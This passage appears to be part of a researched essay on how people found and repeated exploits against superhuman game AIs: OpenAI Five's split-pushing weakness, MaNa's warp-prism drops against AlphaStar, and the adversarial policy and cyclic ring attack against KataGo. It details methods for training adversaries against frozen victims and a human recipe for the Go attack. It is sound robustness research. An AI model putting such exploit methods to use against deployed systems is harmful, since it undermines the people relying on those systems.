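The restricted hero pool probably made split-pushing harder for the humans. Another commenter in the archived discussion of the OG match noted that the heroes best suited to it, who can move around the map quickly, were not among the 17 allowed. The exploit might have been easier in the full game, but a program trained with those heroes would have faced more split-pushing in self-play and might have learned to stop it.

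### Robust or brittle?

Brockman concluded that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses and had not found any "easy-to-execute exploits" like those in hand-written bots. He told GamesBeat that this made OpenAI more confident that people could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

The AI researcher François Chollet read the same test very differently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he called the program "very brittle" because players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably within days. *Diversity is Strength* (2023), a paper about a football-playing program, similarly reported that many players thought OpenAI Five's responses lacked variety, which made its weaknesses easy to exploit, but it gave no figures.

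Brockman was right about how easy the exploit was, at least over four days. Apart from the ten-win team, 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. If split-pushing had been as easy to copy as creep pulling was in 2017, many more teams should have managed it. Perhaps they needed better coordination or more knowledge of the game. They may also have had too little time. The published accounts don't give the dates of the ten wins, but if most came on the last day, hardly anyone would have had a chance to copy the method.

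Chollet was right that people could learn to beat the program repeatedly, but this is hard to see from its 99.4% win rate, which mostly reflects teams that played a game or two and left. If the team with ten wins had lost every game, the rate would have risen only from 99.42% to 99.56%. Still, the results show repeated success by one team, and perhaps a little by four others, rather than a general ability among non-champions to beat the program whenever they liked.

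Berner and colleagues describe the program's performance as superhuman. The match record and the Arena results support this for ordinary play with the restricted set of heroes. The claim fails against people trying to exploit the program, because one team found a strategy that beat it repeatedly.

### What four days could not show

Four days was too short to find out whether the exploit would spread or whether others would follow. Professional teams also had little time to practise. At about 45 minutes a game, the fifty games N0tail wanted would have taken OG more than 37 hours, nearly half the time the Arena was open. So his prediction remains untested. OG's two losses are little evidence either way, but the ten-win team's success makes it more believable.

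The Arena also did not test whether OpenAI could repair the program. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor and switched it off on 22 April. It then trained a new version, Rerun, from scratch, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues report no public test of Rerun. Its win rate shows that it was good at beating OpenAI Five, which did not play like the team that had won ten games against it. Rerun could have had the same weakness to split-pushing and still won nearly all of those games.

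### A larger test in *Honor of Kings*

In 2020 the Chinese company Tencent ran a public test almost ninety times as large as OpenAI Five's, using *Honor of Kings*. This mobile game belongs to the same genre as Dota 2, the multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes it as somewhat simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map and shorter games, and still cites Tencent's results as superhuman performance.

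Tencent had already held public matches with a one-on-one program at ChinaJoy, a games fair, in 2019. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that visitors won only 4 of 2,100 matches, even though each winner would receive a $600 phone. In Seattle, where the prizes were much smaller, visitors had apparently won about one game in twenty against OpenAI's one-on-one bot. Tencent's program may have had fewer flaws, or each visitor may have had fewer attempts to find them.

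Tencent's five-a-side program could play 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye et al., 2020) describes its tests. Over ten weeks from February 2020, the program played weekly matches against professional teams and won 40 of 42. The weekly schedule gave the professionals much more time to think between matches than OG had, and Tencent encouraged them to use their best heroes and try different team strategies. The paper doesn't report how many matches each team played, when the program lost its two matches, or whether Tencent updated it during those weeks.

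The public test ran from 1 to 5 May. Only players at about the game's highest rank could take part, but they could play repeatedly. Those who beat the program received an honorary title and in-game rewards. The program won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%.

Ye and colleagues present this as a more rigorous test than the Arena, and in some ways it was, because the opponents were stronger on average and had an incentive to win, and the sample was very large. Their comparison with OpenAI Five's professional matches is less fair. They credit OpenAI Five with eight wins and no losses, omitting several other wins and all four losses to professional teams in August 2018.

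The public test was large enough to give the average a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points, but the average doesn't show whether anyone found an exploit. Humans won 14,767 matches, about 350 times as many as in the Arena. Those wins could have come from thousands of strong teams that each got lucky once, or from fewer than 1,500 teams that had learned a reliable trick and used it ten times each. Dated win counts for each team would distinguish the two, but the paper gives only the total.

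## AlphaStar's matches against professionals and its anonymous ladder games, 2018–2019

DeepMind, Google's AI company, tested its StarCraft II program AlphaStar in two ways. It first staged matches against two professionals, one of whom eventually beat the program by repeating a simple trick. A few months later, it put AlphaStar on the public ladder under anonymous accounts so that opponents would play as they normally did.

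StarCraft II is mostly a one-on-one game. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources and builds an army. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with its own units, and professionals usually specialise in one.

### Ten private wins

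On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar won all five games of a private match against Dario "TLO" Wünsch. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map.

TLO usually plays Zerg. Synced (2019) reported that he had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and thought he played it decently but not at a professional level. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players. His series is therefore better evidence, but it lasted only five games. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game against him would win all five about one time in twenty, so AlphaStar may have been only slightly stronger than him.

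The program also had the advantage of receiving data on every visible unit across the map at once, while a human has to move a camera to see one screen at a time. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and argued that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Average action rates were a poor guide to whether AlphaStar had a speed advantage. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) examined what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute early on, while switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar peaked at 495 in the middle of a battle, and most of those actions were precise combat commands. In each of its wins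 over MaNa, the program sustained nearly 500 actions a minute or more for at least five seconds of fighting. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional doing this in combat, and concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought this was harder to establish than many critics assumed.

TLO and MaNa also never met the same opponent twice. DeepMind had trained a "league" of agents that played one another, and for each game it drew a different agent from the league's most effective mixture of strategies. This was reasonable because StarCraft II, like rock-paper-scissors, has no single best strategy, so the whole mixture can reasonably count as one player. But a weakness MaNa spotted in one agent might be missing from the next. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2019), TLO defended MaNa's play by explaining how hard it was, without previous experience, to face an opponent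 that played nothing like a human.

### How MaNa won the live game

During the January broadcast, MaNa played an eleventh agent, which had to move a camera as human players do. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players* reported that AlphaStar started better but then made blunders that MaNa could exploit. The agent raided his workers with flying units called oracles and built a larger economy than his. It also had a large army of stalkers, basic walking units that can shoot ground and air targets.

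MaNa responded with a raid of his own:

1. He loaded two immortals, heavy ground units that are very effective against stalkers, into a flying transport called a warp prism and dropped them at AlphaStar's base.
2. AlphaStar pulled its whole army back to deal with them.
3. MaNa picked up the immortals and flew them out of sight before the stalkers could trap them.
4. The army moved off again, MaNa flew back in, and the army turned round.

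He kept doing this successfully. A strong human would probably have left a few stalkers at their base or built a phoenix, a fast flying unit that can chase down a transport. AlphaStar did neither, and even queued another oracle, which cannot attack air units.

Each time AlphaStar's army returned home, it delayed an attack that might well have succeeded. MaNa used the time to build more immortals and research better weapons, while AlphaStar kept relying on stalkers. When he finally advanced on its second base, the stalkers moved indecisively, and he destroyed them and won the game.

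MaNa tied up the agent's entire army with one transport and two units, and he could repeat the tactic because the agent responded the same way each time. This made it a true exploit, at least within that one game. DeepMind wrote in its announcement the same day that professionals had found it easy to beat earlier StarCraft programs by provoking mistakes. It described league training as a way of finding the approaches "least likely to go wrong".

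### Did MaNa adapt, or was the agent weaker?

MaNa had learned from his losses. In the live game he copied AlphaStar's unusual practice of building workers continuously, and he said afterwards that it had worked well. He also thought the agents stuck too rigidly to basic units. After his first drop drew AlphaStar's army back to its base, he knew the next one would do the same.

But he had never played this agent. Unlike the ones that beat him, it had a camera and had been trained for only seven days. One win is also very little evidence, because a player with only a 20% chance of beating an opponent will sometimes win a single game.

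Korzekwa considers three explanations for the result:

- the agent could not cope with the extra work of controlling a camera;
- it had not trained for long enough;
- AlphaStar's agents had easily exploitable flaws all along, obvious enough for any skilled player to find one within a few games, and MaNa found his in the sixth.

He suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. This agent seemed worse than the December ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, as you might expect if it could no longer see both places at once. He notes that it had only as much training as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their internal DeepMind games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

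The point about the camera is a good one, because splitting the army was what the agent failed to do. The 94% figure is less convincing. TLO's opponents trained while the league was still young, but DeepMind trained the camera agent against a league that was already strong, so the agent probably learned more in its seven days. DeepMind rated it above 7,000, roughly level with the agents that had beaten MaNa 5–0.

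That rating doesn't settle the matter either, since it came from games against other agents. If none of them used drops the way MaNa did, an agent could rise to the top of the league without learning to stop them. Korzekwa similarly says the third explanation is hard to dismiss, because without seeing the training games, nobody outside DeepMind could know whether the December agents had the same weakness.

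Two fairly simple experiments could have helped explain why MaNa won the live game. He could have tried the same drops against the agents that had beaten him, and a professional who had never seen AlphaStar could have played the camera agent. DeepMind reported neither. David Silver, who co-led the project, said after the match that MaNa seemed to have found a weakness, but that it was hard to say whether the camera, the shorter training or something else had caused it. The live game therefore shows that MaNa could find and repeat an exploit within a single game against a new agent, but not that five weeks of thinking about AlphaStar had taught him to beat the December version.

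### A league with its own exploiters

DeepMind redesigned the league before its next test, and this time it trained some agents specifically to find flaws in others. All the agents first learned to imitate human games from a collection of 971,000 replays, then trained by trial and error in three roles, which Vinyals and colleagues describe in detail.

Main agents, which DeepMind later tested against humans, try to beat every other agent. Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. DeepMind's October post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's mistakes, and who don't need to be good all-round players themselves.

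When a main exploiter beats all three main agents (one for each race) in more than 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, the system saves a frozen copy of it in the league. The exploiter then restarts from an agent trained to imitate humans, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness than to refine its attack on the old one.

Finding an exploit is useful only if the main agent then practises against it. Main agents spend 35% of their games playing themselves and 50% playing past members of the league. The remaining 15% go to past main exploiters and to old versions of the main agents that they have forgotten how to beat. When agent A picks an opponent from the league's past members, its chance of picking B depends on how often it loses to B:

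chance of picking B ∝ (1 − probability that A beats B)^p

Here p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that wins half its games against A gets a weight of 0.25 and one that wins a tenth gets 0.01, so A plays the harder opponent 25 times as often. Ordinary fictitious self-play would pick both equally often, so a rare but effective exploit would hardly affect training.

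Smaller experiments, with only Protoss and one map, suggest that this helps. An agent trained by plain self-play had an average strength of 1,519 on an Elo scale, almost the same as the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against difficult past opponents. The two agents differed much more in their win rates against whichever past version gave them the most trouble, which averaged 46% for the first and 71% for the second. Adding main exploiters raised the second agent's average strength from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

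The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted its rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player had to beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains some of this gap but far from all of it. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so training was not simply cycling through the same strategies.

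The researchers also wanted to know how the main agents would do against strategies from outside the league. They trained a separate set of "validation agents" to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with cannons or a quick move to flying units, and kept them out of the main agents' training. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a steadily growing share of these strategies. (The caption of the published graph has this backwards, with the validation agents beating the main agents, but the graph's own label and the main text agree.)

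This is real but fairly mild evidence of robustness to unfamiliar opponents. A main agent "beat" a strategy if it won more than 80 of 160 games, so a strategy that won 45% of the time would still count as beaten. DeepMind also picked the 17 strategies in advance. It didn't train a new opponent against the finished main agent to see how quickly one could learn to win, which would have been closer to what MaNa did.

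Vinyals and colleagues see the main exploiters' declining performance over time as another good sign, because it suggests that weaknesses were getting harder to find. But they measured that performance against the whole league, so an exploiter that beat only the latest main agent and lost to every other agent would also have scored badly.

### The anonymous ladder test

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder. It could now play all three races, and it saw the map through a camera view. DeepMind also capped it at 22 actions every five seconds, though a single action could be a whole command to a group of units. TLO, who was by then advising the team and later co-authored the paper, judged the restrictions fair.

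Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a Q&A for players, explained the rules of the experiment. Players could opt in, and most did. The ladder then paired them with AlphaStar in the usual way, by rating, without telling them. AlphaStar didn't learn from these games.

DeepMind tested three versions with each race. The first, trained only to imitate humans, reached an average MMR of 3,699 over 30 games per race, better than 84% of ranked players. The second had trained in the league for 27 days and reached the top 0.5%. DeepMind planned for it to play 60 games per race but stopped early because players had begun to recognise its accounts. Its rating was still rising at that point. The final version had trained for all 44 days and played 30 games per race.

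The table shows AlphaStar's results. The last column uses the formula Blizzard gave DeepMind, which puts one player's chance of beating another at Φ(rating difference / 568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO is a useful comparison because Vinyals and colleagues report his ladder rating, which averaged 6,336 over his 200 most recent games.

| AlphaStar's race | Games won | MMR | Share of ranked players below it | Predicted win rate against TLO |
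|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 46% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 19% |

Each agent's rating is based on only 30 games and has a standard error of at least 130 points, so the Protoss agent may have been somewhat better or worse than TLO. All three agents reached Grandmaster level, the ladder's top league, and on average they placed above 99.8% of ranked players. But the European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and roughly 200 above the Zerg agent.

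The ladder results therefore don't support calling AlphaStar superhuman, even in ordinary play, and Vinyals and colleagues claim only Grandmaster level. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* was less careful, calling the program "essentially" superhuman, although the same article reports that it could not beat the world's best player.

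Vinyals and colleagues write that they chose the test conditions to estimate AlphaStar's strength when opponents' behaviour stays roughly constant from game to game, and that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". This is the most important limitation to consider when judging the test.

DeepMind put a frozen program in front of a large community of skilled StarCraft players, but under rules that prevented them from searching it systematically for weaknesses. Opting in only made a player eligible for a match. Nobody could choose to play AlphaStar, ask for a rematch or find out when it would be online. All three versions together played at most 360 games, about a twentieth of the number in OpenAI Five's four-day Arena.

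### The case for and against hiding the program

According to Blizzard, DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did against people using their usual mix of strategies and to keep conditions the same from match to match. Silver told Scientific American that the team wanted something like a blind experiment.

Keeping AlphaStar anonymous on the ladder was a good way to measure its ordinary strength. Players who knew they were facing a famous program might have tried strange anti-computer tactics, or played carelessly because they expected to lose. The result would then have depended partly on how good those players were at finding tricks. A rating is also most meaningful when a player's strength is fairly stable, so AlphaStar's would have meant much less if its opponents had been learning to beat it during the test. Anonymity was not unusual on the ladder, since human players often use anonymous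 accounts too.

Professional players who enter tournaments have to expect opponents who have watched their old games and prepared for their habits, but AlphaStar never had to deal with this on the ladder. Players did start to identify it after noticing three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, with replays showing actions that would be very difficult for a human. DeepMind treated this as a problem with the experiment, and it spread the final version's games over several accounts and switched between them regularly.

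DeepMind could have run both tests. Once the blind games had produced a rating, it could have left the same frozen agents on the ladder under their own names for a few weeks and let anyone challenge them. This would have needed little computing power, because each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card. MaNa's win had already exposed a specific weakness to check. An open test might have damaged the program's reputation, but it would have shown whether training against the new league's exploiters had fixed such weaknesses.

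### What players found in the replays

Some ladder players later worked out that they had probably played AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes the case of Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator in the league just below Grandmaster. His opponent airlifted workers into his base to fight, and lifted its own buildings off the ground when the game was already lost. Lowko won, watched the replay and saw that his opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that let people select a set of units at once. Korzekwa knew of no human who plays at that level without them.

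Other players shared dozens of replays with the same telltale sign. In some, the program trapped its own units behind its buildings, or crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy. It also stuck with tactics that were plainly failing. Korzekwa thought these mistakes resembled the flaw MaNa had exploited in January, and took the replays as a sign that the agents didn't tend to learn defences against such tricks.

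These replays are suggestive but a poor sample, because people are more likely to share a game in which their opponent did something ridiculous. Korzekwa was writing in September, before DeepMind published its results, and couldn't tell which version had played which game, so some of the oddest behaviour may have come from the version that only imitated humans. The accounts that players identified early on were winning about 90% to 95% of their games, so any flaws they had rarely lost them games against people who weren't looking for those flaws.

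Experts who saw the later version still thought it had weaknesses. MaNa said in DeepMind's October post that, as a professional, he could spot some of them. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. Neither described a method that beat it reliably. Players who spotted a flaw in a replay couldn't test it, because they couldn't choose to play the program again.

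DeepMind published its paper on 30 October 2019, along with the replays of all AlphaStar's ladder games, and said that it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Two days later, Blizzard opened its two-day BlizzCon convention in California, where visitors could knowingly play AlphaStar. Mamiit, in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, called the program nearly impossible to beat but gave no scores, so it is unclear whether any visitor won or found a way to win more than once.

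## How an amateur learned to beat superhuman Go programs

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A program only as good as Lee would win at least four of five games about 20% of the time, so the score alone was modest evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Later programs beat professionals more convincingly. One of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), an article from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, quotes Lee calling AI an "entity that cannot be defeated".

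DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, according to *Humans Turn Go Tables On AI With Help Of Another AI*, and did not release it, so the public never got to probe it. KataGo has been open to everyone since David Wu published it in 2019. Enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and to analyse their games, and by 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. In November of that year, Wang and colleagues announced that they had trained another program to beat KataGo, and one of them then learned to do so himself.

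### Capture, life and passing

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Players usually make a group live by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't escape capture is dead, and players often leave dead stones on the board because they don't need to use moves to remove them. If two opposing groups are trapped against each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to capture, and the first group to run out of liberties dies.

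A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround. Before counting, people agree which stones are dead and remove them, while programs playing each other normally use automatic scoring rules.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the "adversary", to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the "victim". KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played the victim repeatedly and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

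Both programs use a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning, then search through ways the game might continue. The number of positions a program examines before each move is called its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies by assuming the opponent plays as it does. This would be a mistake for the adversary, since KataGo plays very differently. So whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it took a move from KataGo's network. This let the adversary plan moves that would fail against a sensible opponent but work against KataGo. It had no access to the network's internal numbers, but it could run the network on any position and use the output, as anyone who downloads KataGo can.

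This model of KataGo deliberately left out the program's search and used only the network's immediate choice of move, so it underestimated how well KataGo would reply. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, but that multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary started with a randomly initialised network, which would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very little about how to win. Timbers and colleagues, who developed a similar method at DeepMind, seem to have had this problem in chess. Their exploiter learned to beat an early version of a chess program but not later ones, probably because it never won a game against the later ones that it could learn from.

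Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against a weak early version that used no search. It moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest version, the team raised KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before most of these steps.

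Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against a superhuman victim. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position. Nobody could plausibly have trained a better all-round Go player with so little computation, but the team still had to check that the adversary wasn't one.

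### The passing trick

Finding the first flaw took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones there. When the adversary passed, KataGo passed too and lost.

A human referee would have given the game to KataGo, because the scattered stones were dead. But the automatic rules removed only stones that could not survive even if KataGo stopped defending. The rest stayed on the board, and the empty points around them bordered both colours, so those points counted for neither player.

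The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against KataGo without search. Some Go players dismissed the result as a quirk of the rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo was trained and set to play under these rules. That is a fair reason to call the passing trick a flaw in the program, but it had little bearing on whether people could beat KataGo in a normal game. The trick also stopped working once KataGo used as few as 32 visits of search.

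Timbers and colleagues had found a similar flaw in their own copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. In the 2020 version of their work, their exploiter filled most of the board before passing. AlphaZero then passed too, which lost the game under computer scoring. Its network had rated its win as certain. In one position, a longer search corrected the estimate to a 23% chance, but by then the search had visited the pass move so many times that the program still chose it. Timbers and colleagues noted that human players would have removed the dead stones and scored the game as a win for AlphaZero.

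A later version of their exploiter won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues. Their estimates of that opponent's strength, based on several indirect comparisons, ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. CHAI argues that two teams finding distinct exploits in distinct programs is strong evidence of a weakness in AlphaZero-style training itself. The experiments support this, but the flaw described in 2020 is closer to the passing trick than to a way of beating a program under human rules. DeepMind's copy was also private, so outside players couldn't try it.

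### How the cyclic attack works

To block the passing trick, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 test games against this patched version. The team then trained a new adversary against it, which found a flaw unrelated to scoring.

The new attack gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring and then captures it. FAR AI's *Game analysis*, published by the non-profit research organisation behind much of the project, goes through a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits:

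1. The adversary opened badly. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%.
2. At move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played near the edges and let KataGo take the centre.
3. KataGo's stones surrounded the small group and joined up to form a closed ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, using over 100 moves.
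4. KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable.
5. The adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo badly misjudged these positions. In most games it put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Sometimes the estimate swung back and forth. In a game with 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at KataGo's next turn, and above 99% again four moves later. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and dropped sharply for the last time at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring.

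Wu thinks KataGo's network miscounts the liberties of the ring. He proposed this in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way to count a group's liberties would be to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties at each one. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, making a group in serious danger look very safe.

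The best evidence for this explanation comes from editing positions. Wu found that the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if he kept the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues changed a single stone in one position, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the same groups were alive and the best moves were the same. Wu was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. He estimated that vulnerable large rings occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so learning a more complicated way of counting would rarely have helped KataGo.

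### Could more search save KataGo?

The adversary used only 600 visits in all the matches below. The first two rows are based on 1,000 games each and the last two on 50 each.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's estimated level in ordinary play | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weak professional | 100% |
| 4,096 | Well above the best humans | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Higher still | 82% |
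| 10 million | Higher still | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. They linked results between programs to results against professionals, assuming that ratings carry over from one opponent to another. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary play, but it fails when a player uses an exploit.

With only 50 games per row, the drop from 82% to 72% could be luck, but the overall decline is real. More search helps KataGo detect the danger. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save a game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

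The adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps earlier. In 25 of its wins against a low-search KataGo, the last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits. Searching 10 million visits also takes over an hour per move, even on a high-end home computer. In five positions from other games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

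### The novice who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he also beat the earlier adversary, which used the passing trick, by more than 250 points in both of their games. These results are extremely non-transitive, since a novice can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat top professionals, let alone novices.

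The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search expected Wang to play like KataGo. But the team also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where the public played it more than 2,300 times in a month. It settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. (Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks then count up.)

The adversary also won some games against two other strong programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although its search wrongly treated both as KataGo. A team member pointed out in the blog post's comments that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top human would imply a rating in the world's top 250. This calculation and KGS's ratings therefore produce very different estimates of the same program's strength.

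Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top tests did not include a narrowly specialized player like this one, which can lose to a novice but beats one of the strongest programs nearly every time.

### What Kellin Pelrine could do without a computer

A program's exploit might depend on calculations that no person could carry out. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tested this by studying records of the adversary's games and then trying the cyclic attack himself, with no computer help while playing. He was an amateur ranked 6 dan, which was one level below the top amateur rank according to a Financial Times report excerpted by the American Go Association.

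| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Normal games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot given 3, 5 and 9 extra stones | Won every time |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, and the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Press reports often left out which program the 14 wins were against. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, for instance, said only that he had beaten KataGo. The bot's strength on KGS is good evidence that he was beating a top program, but these 14 wins were separate from his wins at 100,000 visits.

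Fifteen games are enough to show that the attack was reliable against this bot. The results are consistent with a long-run win rate as low as about 68%, but a 6-dan amateur playing normally would expect to lose nearly every game. The nine games against Leela Zero leave the exact rate much less certain, but they still show that the attack works. CHAI suggests that even the best humans would struggle to win 1% of their games against a program like this. A player with a 1% chance of winning each game would win six or more out of nine about once in 12 billion sets of nine games.

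FAR AI presents the wins at 100,000 visits as examples and does not report how many attempts they took. The wins show that a person can beat these programs at settings far above human level, but not how often this happens.

Pelrine's win after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap is perhaps the most striking result. The bot started with nine stones already on the board, enough for a top human player to beat practically anyone. Pelrine still built a group inside the bot's territory and surrounded the stones around it. His encirclement had several gaps, and the bot could easily have saved its group, but it never did, and it resigned at move 227.

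His method was essentially the adversary's, carried out by a much better Go player:

- He built a small group that KataGo would surround, and left it room to form a ring.
- He lightly surrounded the ring, without worrying much about whether his outer stones could live on their own.
- He made sure of the capture before the program began defending.
- He kept enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

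*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* notes that the program often makes the attack easier by playing unimportant moves elsewhere, as it does when it is far ahead. The post also warns that most readers couldn't follow the recipe, because it requires sound basic Go skills. But a player may not need to be as strong as Pelrine. A player in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentioned that a 5-kyu amateur, several ranks below Pelrine, had reported a successful attempt two months earlier.

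Other players soon repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues list human wins against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. In April 2023 the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated the method in a YouTube video, and a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten versions of KataGo even after giving them nine stones. The exploit spread more easily than split-pushing seems to have spread during OpenAI Five's four days in public. Go players had months, could study complete game records, and didn't need four teammates.

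FAR AI's *Vision transformer* adds another Chinese program, Golaxy, to the list of vulnerable systems and notes that all of them use convolutional networks. AlphaGo did too, so it may well have had the same weakness, though nobody outside DeepMind can check.

### Why years of public play missed it

Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used either flaw against KataGo before, although the public had used the program heavily for about three years. Some press accounts went further, and the Financial Times called the flaw Pelrine used "previously unknown", which is not quite right.

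Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that the problem with rings was first noticed "in like 2020 or 2021". He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, and found that they misjudged such positions in the same way. But Wang and colleagues, who discussed the history with Wu, say that nobody knew players could exploit the weakness consistently. They themselves learned of it only after their adversary had found it. Experts had therefore seen the error in individual positions but hadn't realised that a player could create such a position in nearly every game.

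People could play KataGo as often as they liked, change how they played from game to game and inspect its network. Wang and colleagues compare this to running an attack on it. Yet bots that used KataGo's network without any search still ranked alongside top European players on KGS. If repeated play by a large community were enough to expose serious flaws, it should have exposed them easily in these bots.

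CHAI suggests that the passing flaw may have lasted so long because it didn't affect play under human rules. If people had been able to win that way, someone might have discovered the flaw and the developers might have fixed it. This explanation is plausible for the passing flaw, but the cyclic attack works under human rules and people had missed it too.

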